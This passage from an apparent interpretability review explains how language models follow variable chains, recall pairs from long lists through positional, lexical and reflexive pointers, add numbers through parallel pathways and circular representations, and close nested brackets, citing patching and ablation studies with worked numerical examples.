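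Wu and colleagues report no comparable result. Their shortcut writes to the colon position at layer 1, while the general method moves digits through other positions. The general method may have developed alongside the shortcut.

Early strategies can also disappear while parts of their circuits survive. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to label a handwritten character after two labelled examples. At first, the network copied the label of the matching example. Later, it chose the label it had learned for that character during training, as long as that label appeared in the prompt. When they swapped the labels of the two examples so that the strategies gave different answers, the output followed the examples early in training and the learned labels later. The second layer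 barely changed during this shift, because the new strategy reused that layer's heads.

A general method does not always develop, either. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), Lin, Xie and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on chains of sums such as "a=2+5, b=a+3, c=b+4", with results taken modulo 23. When the steps always came in order, the network worked through them one at a time. It solved every test problem with up to five steps, the maximum in training, and nearly 90% of those with seven.

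When Lin and colleagues shuffled the steps, the network instead learned to combine the numbers directly, without working out the variables. This works for addition in any order, but it fails when a variable follows a minus sign, as in "b=3−a", because subtracting a reverses the sign of every number inside it. The order of the steps may explain why this network never replaced its shortcut. Wu and colleagues' programs define every variable before using it, so values can move forward along the chain. A shuffled problem may use a variable before defining it, and a token can't receive information from later tokens.

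### Longer chains in pretrained language models

Language models trained on ordinary text can also follow variable chains, but only short ones if they have to answer immediately. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) tested 13 such models on programs with three separate chains. The longest chains that the models followed with at least 80% accuracy had between 1.4 and 3.6 lines (fractions are interpolated). Qwen3-8B picked the correct value from the three 83.5% of the time on three-line chains, 54% on four-line chains and 41.5% on five-line chains, where guessing would give 33%.

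Chain length determines difficulty in these programs, and the models show no effective fallback on long chains. They may still use a heuristic that doesn't help. The programs shuffle the order of the chains, so a rule like "take the first value" would also score at chance.

In Qwen3-8B, information about which chain a line belongs to passes from line to line, but only as far as line four. The query can resolve one or two more references, and the model copies the value to the output much later, near layer 32 of 36. In Wu and colleagues' network, by contrast, the digit itself moves along the chain.

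The model has enough layers to follow longer chains. Jin and colleagues trained a 65,537-parameter add-on at layer 14, leaving all the model's weights unchanged. In programs with two chains, this raised accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%. With the add-on, information about which chain a line belongs to travelled much further along the chain, through attention heads that the model already had. When they blocked attention in layers 14 to 22 from each line to the line it refers to, accuracy on chains of six, eight and twelve lines fell back to chance. The same block in layers 23 to 29 had almost no effect.

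## Recalling pairs from a long list: a position signal that weakens

The programs in the previous section required several look-ups in a row. A prompt such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" requires only one, and pretrained language models rarely get it wrong, even with ten pairs in the list. The method they use still changes with the list's length and the pair's position, although this hardly affects their accuracy.

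The model can answer by position, working out that "pie" is in the second clause and then retrieving the name from that clause. Feng and Steinhardt (2024), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, intervened on models' activity and found that the two members of a pair carry matching signals, which they called binding IDs. Later studies interpreted these signals as marking the pair's place in the list. But the strongest evidence that models use position came from lists of two or three pairs. With seven pairs, position predicted the models' answers much less well.

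Gur-Arieh and colleagues extended the lists to 20 pairs or triples. Position still determined the answer at both ends of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and two other mechanisms had more influence.

### Three kinds of pointer

Before retrieving an answer, the model gathers information at the last token of the prompt about where the answer is in the list. This information acts as a pointer, and each mechanism uses a different kind of pointer.

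The *positional mechanism* points to a place, such as "second group". The *lexical mechanism* uses the word in the question. Asked what Ann loves, the model looks for the group that contains "Ann" and retrieves the other word. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes the lexical mechanism as perhaps the most intuitive, "correct" one.

The *reflexive mechanism* uses a pointer to the answer itself, which word order can make necessary. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "tea" can hold information about Tim, so a question about Tim can lead straight to "tea". The question "Who loves tea?" can't lead straight to "Tim", because "tea" comes later and the position of "Tim" can't hold any information about it. However, the position of "tea" can store a pointer to "Tim". The model finds "tea" in the list, picks up the pointer and follows it back to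 "Tim".

The results fit this explanation. In the middle of the list, the reflexive mechanism had the most influence when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism had the most when the answer came last. In groups of three where the answer came second, both mechanisms contributed.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also blocked attention between particular tokens in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. When the answer came first in its group, blocking attention from the key word in the question to the same word in the list and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came second, accuracy was still 90% even with the key word's attention to every listed word blocked. Unlike a lexical pointer, which needs only the question, a reflexive pointer has to come from the list. But the reflexive mechanism probably doesn't account for the whole drop to 6%, because the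 model presumably also has to find "tea" in the list to work out its place.

### A patch that separates them

To tell the three mechanisms apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired each original prompt with a *counterfactual* one, whose pointers lead to different words in the original list:

| | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
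| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They ran the model on the counterfactual prompt and copied its activity at the last token into the run on the original prompt. They did this at the last layer before retrieval begins. The model then has the original list but the pointers from the question about Ann, so its answer shows which pointer it followed:

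- "jam" means the positional pointer, because Ann was in group 2 of the counterfactual list and group 2 of the original contains jam.
- "ale" means the lexical pointer, because Ann loves ale in the original.
- "pie" means the reflexive pointer, because it points to "pie" wherever that word appears.
- "tea" means that the patch had no effect.

"Pie" is also the answer to the counterfactual question, so the patch might have copied a finished answer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the counterfactual prompt with a word that is not in the original prompt, such as "cod". A finished answer would make the model say "cod", but a pointer would fail because the original prompt has no "cod" to point to. The model did not answer "cod" until they patched one layer later. It can therefore name a retrieved word that is not in the list, so the patch at the earlier layer must have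 carried a pointer.

### How position loses its precision

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine had to find which box holds an object and recall who played which music on which instrument. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did eight more tasks, with subjects such as laboratory experiments and sports events. The same pattern appeared throughout, and varying the wording of the groups made no difference. In the Qwen family, position had more influence in larger models.

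The 20% figure counts only answers from the exact group that the positional pointer indicated. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, so position has more influence in the middle of the list than the figure suggests.

When Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two models on every list length from 3 to 20 groups, position gradually lost influence in the middle as the lists grew, with no clear switch point. Difficulty therefore depends on a group's place in the list as well as the list's length. The tenth group is easy to find by position in a list of ten, where it comes last, but not in a list of twenty. In a list of three, two of the three groups are at an end, which may be why the early studies found position sufficient.

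Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, looked for the boundary without assuming that it depended on place. They gave Gemma-2-2B lists of ten groups and kept the prompts it answered correctly, over 98% of them. They patched activity between pairs of prompts in both directions and linked two prompts if position predicted both results. Then they searched for a large set of prompts that were almost all linked to each other. The set consisted mostly of questions about the first three groups and the last one, while most questions about the fourth to ninth groups fell outside it.

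The change therefore happens among prompts that the model gets right, so accuracy alone would not reveal it. The exact boundary matters less, because the search must put every prompt inside or outside the set and would split even a gradual change in two. A classifier that used the model's internal features separated the prompts better than one that used only the group's place, so place does not fully explain where the position signal works.

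*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) helps explain why the signal blurs. Zhou measured how the activity at the last token changes when the question switches from the first fact in a list to the second. Averaged over many lists, this change gives a direction that means roughly "one fact later". Zhou added it to the activity for new lists of four facts, with different names and foods, and did the same for every other pair of places. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the answer from the intended place 84% of the time, Gemma-3-4B 54% and Llama-3.1-8B 36%. Random directions of the same length almost never worked.

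In lists of up to eight facts, the activity for neighbouring places became more similar further down the list. The closer a place's activity was to that of its nearest neighbour, the less reliably Zhou could steer the model to it. To see why, suppose that neighbouring places lie a distance d apart along a line, and that random noise with standard deviation s shifts the signal. The model picks the wrong place if the noise moves the signal more than halfway to a neighbour. When d = 4s, the chance of this is about 2% for each neighbour. When d = s, it is about 31%, or 62% for a place with neighbours on both sides.

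The last fact has a neighbour on only one side, which may be why steering usually recovered slightly at the end of the list. The first fact was still the easiest to reach. Zhou also found that removing the later facts barely changed the direction for an earlier place, so the model seems to set the direction for each place as it reads. Adding more groups then makes an earlier one harder to find because there are more places to confuse it with.

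### Adding the three signals together

To test whether the three mechanisms explain the model's behaviour together, Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined them into one formula. For a list of n groups, it gives a logit to the candidate answer in each group i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers indicate. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so the positional signal also raises the logits of nearby groups. Its width, σ, depends on where i_P is in the list. The expression 1{i = i_L} equals 1 for group i_L and 0 for every other group, so the lexical signal raises only that group's logit. The reflexive signal works the same way for i_R. The weights w and the numbers α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour.

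This example uses a list of 20 groups and made-up values: w_pos = 10, w_lex = 3, w_ref = 2, α = −14, β = 14 and γ = 0.5. The lexical pointer indicates group 5, and the reflexive pointer indicates group 15. The positional pointer indicates either the last group or one in the middle. We get each group's probability by raising e to the power of its logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all the groups.

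| | Positional pointer to group 20 | Positional pointer to group 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the curve, σ | 0.5 | 4 |
| Logit of the group it indicates | 7.98 | 1.00 |
| Logit of the group before that | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| Logit of group 5 (lexical) | 3.00 | 3.46 |
| Logit of group 15 (reflexive) | 2.00 | 2.46 |
| Probability of the positional answer | 98% | 4% |
| Probability of the lexical answer | 1% | 42% |
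| Probability of the reflexive answer | under 1% | 16% |

In the middle of the list, the positional signal is so diffuse that group 10 gets almost the same logit as group 9. The remaining 38% of the probability goes to the other groups, especially those near group 10.

On an ordinary prompt about group 10, all three pointers agree and their contributions add up to 6.00. The right answer then has a probability of about 93%, compared with 8% if position were the only signal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma-2-2B. When they made the positional pointer agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer that both indicated.

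Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the lexical and reflexive mechanisms as compensating for the noisy positional one, but nothing in the formula detects the noise or responds to it. In the example, the lexical weight is 3 whether the positional signal is sharp or blurred, and the lexical mechanism gains influence only because the positional one weakens. The fitted weights do vary with position in the list. In the example that Gur-Arieh and colleagues display, the weights are lower at the start, flat through the middle and slightly higher at the end. The rise at the end does not look like compensation, because the positional mechanism works well there.

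The formula also leaves out some ways the signals interact. For example, when the lexical and positional pointers indicate nearby groups, the lexical signal gets stronger and the positional one weaker.

### How well the mixture fits

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the formula's probabilities with those of Gemma-2-2B on the music task, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. The mixture scored 0.95. A positional mechanism that always picks exactly the indicated group scored 0.44, lower than the 0.5 from giving every group the same probability.

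Position is more useful than the gap between 0.95 and 0.44 suggests. A rule that puts all its probability on one group gets a very low score whenever the model's answer is one group away. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues kept only the positional term but let it spread probability over nearby groups, it scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer stood in its group. The lexical and reflexive terms alone scored about 0.67. All three terms are necessary for the best fit, but much of the older account's failure comes from treating position as exact.

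These scores describe average behaviour. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to probabilities averaged over 150 patched runs for each combination of the three pointers. The fit alone therefore does not rule out a model that follows a single pointer on each run.

Another of their experiments makes this less likely. They changed the counterfactual prompts so that the lexical or reflexive pointer led to a word missing from the original list. If a run contained only that pointer, the patch should have left the model with no usable pointer. Instead, the model answered by position, and its answers scattered around the indicated group. The positional signal was evidently still present, which suggests a blend of signals, though the logits of individual runs would be more direct evidence.

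This experiment also shows that position alone is not precise enough in the middle of a long list. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms count as fallbacks here because their influence grows where position is insufficient. But position can also serve as a fallback, since the model relied on it when the other pointers failed.

### Long stretches of text between the groups

Real documents rarely consist of bare lists, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups in the boxes task, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. Gemma-2-2B's mix of mechanisms changed little until the text reached about ten times its original length. Beyond that, the lexical mechanism lost influence, and positional answers and near misses became slightly more common. At 10,000 tokens, the positional signal was almost gone in the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger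 in the second half.

Adding more groups blurs the positional signal and gives the sharper mechanisms more influence. Adding a lot of text also makes position less reliable, but it weakens the lexical mechanism too, so the model depends more on position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models make more mistakes about information in the middle of a long text.

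### The mechanism that takes over need not be cruder

Brinkmann and colleagues' path-finding network adds a rule of thumb when its exact search runs out of layers. By contrast, the model recalling pairs from a long list relies more on mechanisms that are more precise than its position signal. Matching the word in the question would be a clean algorithm if it worked perfectly, because it would give the right answer for a list of any length.

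Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small transformer to read a list of coloured shapes and a list that assigned an item to each shape, then name the item for a given colour. It was always right with up to eight shapes, the range used in training, but its accuracy averaged 37.2% with more. Patching showed that the model relied almost entirely on position, and it had no other method to fall back on.

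Buzeta and colleagues next trained the same network on pictures of the shapes, where it could not rely on order, and then on a mixture of pictures and text. The training examples still never had more than eight shapes. On longer text lists, the network's accuracy rose to 69.5%, and patching showed that it now mostly matched content. Adding meaningless tokens to the text instead, to get the network used to longer inputs, raised accuracy only to 57.5%.

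Language models also differ in how much they rely on position to begin with. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models with lists of 20 groups. They used the same ten tasks, with a separate test for each word a question could ask for, for a total of 29 tests. Thirteen of the models use RoPE in every layer. This standard technique makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. The other nine models are hybrids that vary RoPE between layers or leave it out of some.

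In all the standard models, position was the most common of the three mechanisms. In all the hybrids, the lexical or reflexive mechanism was more common. The table gives the percentage of patched answers that followed each mechanism in four of the models:

| Model | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Other answer | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (standard) | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 |
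| Llama-3.1-8B (standard) | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B (hybrid) | 20.9 | 19.7 | 42.5 | 14.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-4-2B (hybrid) | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggested that their pattern was universal, but all nine of their models were of the standard type. The column of other answers is also a reason for caution, because between 6.5% and 43.2% of patched answers, depending on which of the 22 models was tested, followed none of the three pointers exactly. Some of these are probably near misses by position, but the percentages don't show how many.

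Because the 22 models differ in many ways besides RoPE, Enouen and Galhotra compared small models that other researchers had trained on the same data. In one design, half of the layers could attend only to the nearest 128 tokens, and only those layers used RoPE. On the boxes task, this design had a positional share of 10.0%, compared with 17.6% for the standard design, and a lexical share of 68.6%, compared with 56.6%. A design with the same short-range layers but RoPE in every layer did not show this shift.

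Probes on the listed answers suggest a reason. They identified an answer's place in the list 94.8% of the time in the standard model but only 82.7% in the hybrid, while they identified the object paired with the answer about 99% of the time in both. A model that represents position poorly seems to learn to rely more on content. This is the best evidence that a weak positional signal leads to greater use of the other mechanisms, but the adjustment happens during training, not in response to a particular question.

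Matching by content is less reliable when the content is similar. Enouen and Galhotra hid four numbers in a long text, each labelled with a four-word key, and asked for one of them. When the keys had no words in common, the standard model was right 97.0% of the time and the hybrid 88.2%. When they shared two words, the figures were 84.6% and 57.4%. The hybrid did much better when it had to find and return several numbers. The shift to matching by content may not fully explain these differences, because the design with RoPE in every layer doesn't make that shift and also did worse than the standard model on the similar keys.

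### Whether the blurred signal causes ordinary mistakes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found near misses in patched runs, where the pointers disagree. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) looks at mistakes on ordinary prompts. Each prompt contained a list of names with a task for each, then 256 tokens of unrelated text, then a question about one name's task.

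In all seven models tested, an item's position in the list helped predict whether the model would get it wrong. However, the models did better on early items, and accuracy did not recover at the end of the list. When a model was wrong, it named a neighbour of the right answer no more often than chance, whereas a blurred positional signal alone would make it name neighbours often.

Ravulapalli and Chadha's result doesn't refute the three-mechanism account, because they tested only the positional part, and the lexical and reflexive pointers also affect ordinary answers. They add that the text after the list may have removed the advantage of the last items, and that the two settings are not directly comparable. But their result leaves open how many of language models' mistakes on long lists come from the blurred positional signal.

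*Slot Machines* (2026) reports that recent frontier models can do a task that seems to require storing several pairings at a single token, while the smaller models it examined struggle. The paper suggests that the frontier models may have developed more sophisticated ways to track which items belong together.

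## Small sums and nested brackets: many simple rules combined

Language models recall a pair from a long list by adding up three signals. On short arithmetic problems, they may add up hundreds of signals, most of which narrow the answer down only a little. The same signals can act on both easy and hard inputs, so a model can fail on hard ones without switching to a different method.

### Two pathways for 36 + 59

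Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, can add two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. To see how, researchers replaced the model's MLPs with a more readable substitute built from *features*, which each tend to respond to one recognisable property of the text. They then traced which features led to the answer. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel pathways.

One pathway estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for that rough combination, which activates a feature for totals near 92. The other pathway handles only the last digits. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" works like an entry in a memorised table, and it activates a feature for totals ending in 5. Together the pathways give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

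Neither pathway is enough alone, but together they need no carrying. The tens digits, 3 and 5, add up to only 8, but the size estimate already puts the total in the nineties. (Haiku describes carrying the one when asked how it got the answer.)

Interventions support the view that the size and last-digit pathways are separate. Suppressing the size features of the two numbers weakened the rest of the size pathway but did not affect the last-digit pathway. Suppressing the table entry for 6 and 9 spread the model's output over a range of about five numbers, as would be expected if the model still computed the sum's approximate size but not its last digit.

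The same table entry is active when Haiku completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. This is good evidence that the entry determines the last digit, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

### Which sums strain the estimate

Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so if the last digit is right, the estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true sum. For 36 + 59, the last digit is 5, so any estimate between 90 and 100 gives 95, but an estimate of 88 gives 85.

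Suppose the estimate came from rounding each number to the nearest ten. For 34 + 47, this gives 30 + 50 = 80, and the nearest number ending in 1 is 81, which is correct. For 34 + 44, it gives 30 + 40 = 70, and the nearest number ending in 8 is 68, but the sum is 78. Sums would be difficult when both numbers round in the same direction, because the errors add up. Rounding to the nearest five would remove the problem, because each number would be off by at most 2 and the total by at most 4.

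Haiku's estimate presumably doesn't follow a fixed rounding rule, so its errors may look more like random noise. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the estimate would be off by more than 5 about 1% of the time. With a standard deviation of 4, that would happen about 21% of the time. So if the estimate gets less precise as numbers grow, accuracy could fall steeply on larger sums even though the procedure stays the same.

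A model that fails this way should make errors of exactly ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found this pattern in GPT-J, an open model from 2021. They gave it all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it got 80.5% right. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether forgotten carries could explain the answers that are ten too low. If so, these errors should be more common when the last digits add up to ten or more, but they found no significant difference. They concluded that the model probably goes wrong when it turns its internal sum into an output. Its logits rise and fall with a period of ten, so numbers ten above and ten below the right answer also get high scores. The logits tend to be lower for larger numbers, which would explain why answers are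 more often too low than too high and why the model does worse when both numbers are large.

GPT-J is much weaker than Haiku, so its errors are only indirect evidence about which sums are hard for Haiku. But they show that an answer can have the right last digit and the wrong size without a failed carry. Longer numbers, where carries matter more, raise separate problems.

### Neurons that each narrow the answer down

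Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied the computation at the level of single neurons. An MLP contains thousands of neurons. Each responds to some pattern in its input and adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the strength of its response, to the residual stream.

The study covered Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on sums, differences, products and whole-number divisions with numbers up to 300. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, and about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the later MLP layers were enough to preserve most of the behaviour.

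Many of these neurons follow rules that a person can recognise. For example, one neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to odd numbers, to numbers that leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number, or to certain digits in certain places. Some respond when the two numbers are equal.

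To see how such rules can produce an exact answer, take 226 − 68 and three rules, of which only the first is the real one from layer 24:

- The result is between 150 and 180.
- The result is between 140 and 160.
- The result ends in 8.

If each rule adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits it, the logit of 158 rises by 3 and no other number's rises by more than 2. Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics* because the rules are independent and their order doesn't matter. Unlike the rule about dead ends in the path-finding network, most of these rules allow the correct answer but also allow many other numbers.

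An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule. It counted a match if the rule covered at least 60% of the inputs that activated the neuron most. Nikankin and colleagues then ablated all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and generally fell less on other problems. Ablating neurons from several of the rules that apply to a problem did much more damage than ablating the same number of neurons from rules that don't. So the model relies on the rules that apply to a problem, but it can often solve the problem without any one of them.

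These experiments used problems that the models had answered correctly. To study failures, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right and 50 wrong answers from Llama3-8B. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, although the researchers had suspected that too few rules might cover them. Together, however, those neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less. The sample is small and the difference is slight, but there is no sign of a separate method for hard problems. The same collection of rules seems to run and sometimes fails to raise the right answer's logit enough.

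The rules developed gradually during Pythia-6.9B's training and did not replace an earlier method. Ablating them was already very damaging at the earliest point when the model was good enough at arithmetic to test.

### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the computation differently. They argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent a number as a position on several circles at once, along with a position on a line:

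B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Each T is the *period* of a circle, the number of steps after which it repeats. On the circle of 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 share a position. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability research company Goodfire, gives the example of 17, which is at 1 on the circle of 2, at 2 on the circle of 5, at 7 on the circle of 10 and at 17 on the circle of 100. The line and a circle together form a spiral, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a *helix*.

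Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. On the circle of 10, neighbouring numbers are 36° apart. For 36 + 59, the angles are 216° (for 6) and 324° (for 9). They add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, the angle for 5. On the circle of 100, where neighbours are 3.6° apart, 129.6° (for 36) plus 212.4° (for 59) gives 342°, the angle for 95.

The circle of 100 contains the full answer, but small errors matter more there. If both results are off by 11°, the circle of 100 points to about 92 instead of 95, while the circle of 10 still points most closely to 5. The large circle therefore gives the answer's approximate size and the small one gives its exact last digit, much like the two pathways in Haiku. An error of 18° is enough to confuse neighbouring digits on the circle of 10, and it shifts the estimate from the circle of 100 by 5, the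 limit derived above.

A line alone would work poorly for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one to GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly (R² = 0.997) and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's causal evidence for the helix is strong. They patched the first number's activity from one sum into another and measured how much this raised the logit of the original sum's answer. At the best layer, the real activity raised it by 8.34, a fitted helix by 7.21, a general compression with as many dimensions as the helix by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. The evidence for how the model combines two helices is weaker, because they couldn't isolate the operation that builds the helix for the sum. In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build that helix,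 and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an output.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) came closer to that operation in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model works out 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though the months also form a circle inside the model, which might have let it move six places around the circle instead. It uses the same neurons for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

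Layer 18 has 28 of these neurons, about 0.2% of its MLP. They fall into groups by period, and the outputs of each group add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on one circle. Ablating all 28 reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the layer's MLP reduced it only to 86%. Most of the drop to 86% came from sums of two large numbers, probably because the 28 leave out some neurons with long periods.

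Two of the 28 respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Ablating just these two shifted probability from the right answer to its immediate neighbours. The small circles therefore seem to separate numbers that the large circles place close together.

Harder calendar questions also show that a model can add correctly and still give a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B makes most of its mistakes on months when the count passes December. Feucht and colleagues took the model's activity on such questions and patched it into an ordinary sum, where the model would output a number instead of a month. On questions the model had answered wrongly, the patched run gave the correct total 63% of the time. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model may have computed 30 correctly and then failed to convert it to June. The weak step past December is therefore often the conversion, although the outputs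 alone would suggest that the model adds less well there.

When they steered the model by moving its activity to a chosen position on the circles, they had to make the signal ten times as strong as normal. Feucht and colleagues take this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully override later computation, and Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete. Further training seems to improve the same circles. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* does not introduce a new format for numbers in this model, but

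 this 2026 paper reports that fine-tuning sharpened the base-10 circles that were already there.

### Whether the accounts conflict

These accounts mostly describe the same computation at different levels. The circles are how a model represents numbers, and the rules are what individual neurons do with those numbers. A neuron that responds to even results implements a rule and also uses the circle of 2. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 could use a large circle or the line. Haiku's features, which estimate size or determine a last digit, would fit either description.

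Researchers still disagree about whether the parts form an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues say that they don't, and regard circular features as only part of a larger mixture. The 28 neurons are evidence against the strongest version of that view, because the neurons within each group combine to compute the sum's position on a circle, which is more organised than a set of unrelated contributions. But a purely circular account is also incomplete, because some of Haiku's features respond to numbers that start with certain digits, such as 95, and these numbers don't occur at regular intervals. Kantamneni and Tegmark found weaker evidence for their method in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and suggest that it may be one of several methods at work.

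The studies also used different sums. GPT-J got 80.5% right with numbers below 100 and a short instruction, but 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, which used numbers up to 300 and no instruction. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers separately from smaller ones. Some of the disagreement may come from the range of numbers, and a comparison on the same sums, sorted by size, would help show whether it does.

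### Closing brackets

In arithmetic, most of the rules favour the right answer. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studies a task where many components favour wrong answers. A language model is given a line of code such as "print(str(691" and has to close the brackets. The difficulty variable is the number of brackets to close, from one to four, and each additional "str(" increases it by one.

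They tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. All seven were at least 99% accurate with one or two brackets, but most did much worse with three or four:

| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

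The correct answer changes along with depth, because each of these models has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets. The longer tokens are probably also rarer in training text, which could lower accuracy by itself.

Rai and colleagues examined the attention heads and neurons that directly affect the output. They converted each component's contribution into logits and checked which of the four bracket tokens it favoured. Most of the accurate components were accurate at only one depth. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 heads reached 70% accuracy at one depth, six at two depths and one at all four. That last head was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%. The head attends mainly to the name of the first function whose bracket is still open.

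Most components raise the logits of wrong tokens along with the right one. One neuron in CodeLlama-7b favours a single closing bracket when its activation is negative, and both three and four brackets when it is positive. It therefore helps with a prompt that needs four brackets, but it also supports the most likely mistake, which is three. Rai and colleagues conclude that models fail because many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones, not because the models lack a reliable method.

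To test this, Rai and colleagues ranked the components by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the most reliable ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy with three and with four brackets from 0% to about 100%. With 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% for every number of brackets, except GPT-2 Small with four, an exception they couldn't explain. Strengthening neurons instead of heads did little in the smaller models.

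Strengthening the useful heads didn't damage the models' other skills. On a standard programming test, strengthening 20 heads barely changed the scores of CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b, and raised Llama2-7b's score from 11.6% to 17.1%. The gains in arithmetic were less consistent. Pythia-6.9b improved from 14.4% to 34.7% on multiplication, while GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition.

This is strong evidence that models that always get the answer wrong still contain a usable signal for the right token. It is weaker evidence about what causes the errors, because the intervention strengthened reliable components and left the unreliable ones in place, and a strong enough correct signal could override almost any source of error. It also doesn't single out one reliable method, since in Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads brought accuracy to about 100%.

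### A switch without a switching device

GPT-2 XL's accuracy falls from 100% with two brackets to 0% with three. Two pathways that always run can produce this drop, even though it looks like a switch from one method to another.

Suppose an exact pathway gives the right token a logit of 6 − d at difficulty d, so that its signal weakens steadily. A heuristic always gives a particular wrong token a logit of 2.5. The right token's lead is then

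(6 − d) − 2.5 = 3.5 − d

The right token leads 3 to 2.5 at d = 3 and trails 2 to 2.5 at d = 4. The answer flips even though neither pathway has turned on or off and nothing in the network has measured the difficulty. The exact pathway's logit contribution has dropped by only 1, as it does at every other step.

The probabilities change more gradually. If these are the only two tokens, the right one has probability 1 / (1 + e^−(3.5−d)), which is 82% at d = 2, 62% at d = 3, 38% at d = 4 and 18% at d = 5. The sharp change comes from taking the token with the highest score.

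How sharply accuracy falls from d = 3 to d = 4 depends on how much the lead varies between prompts. With a standard deviation of 0.25, accuracy falls from about 98% to 2%. With a standard deviation of 1, it falls only from 69% to 31%. In the bracket task, prompts of the same depth differ only in a three-digit number, so a sudden drop is not surprising and is poor evidence of a switch.

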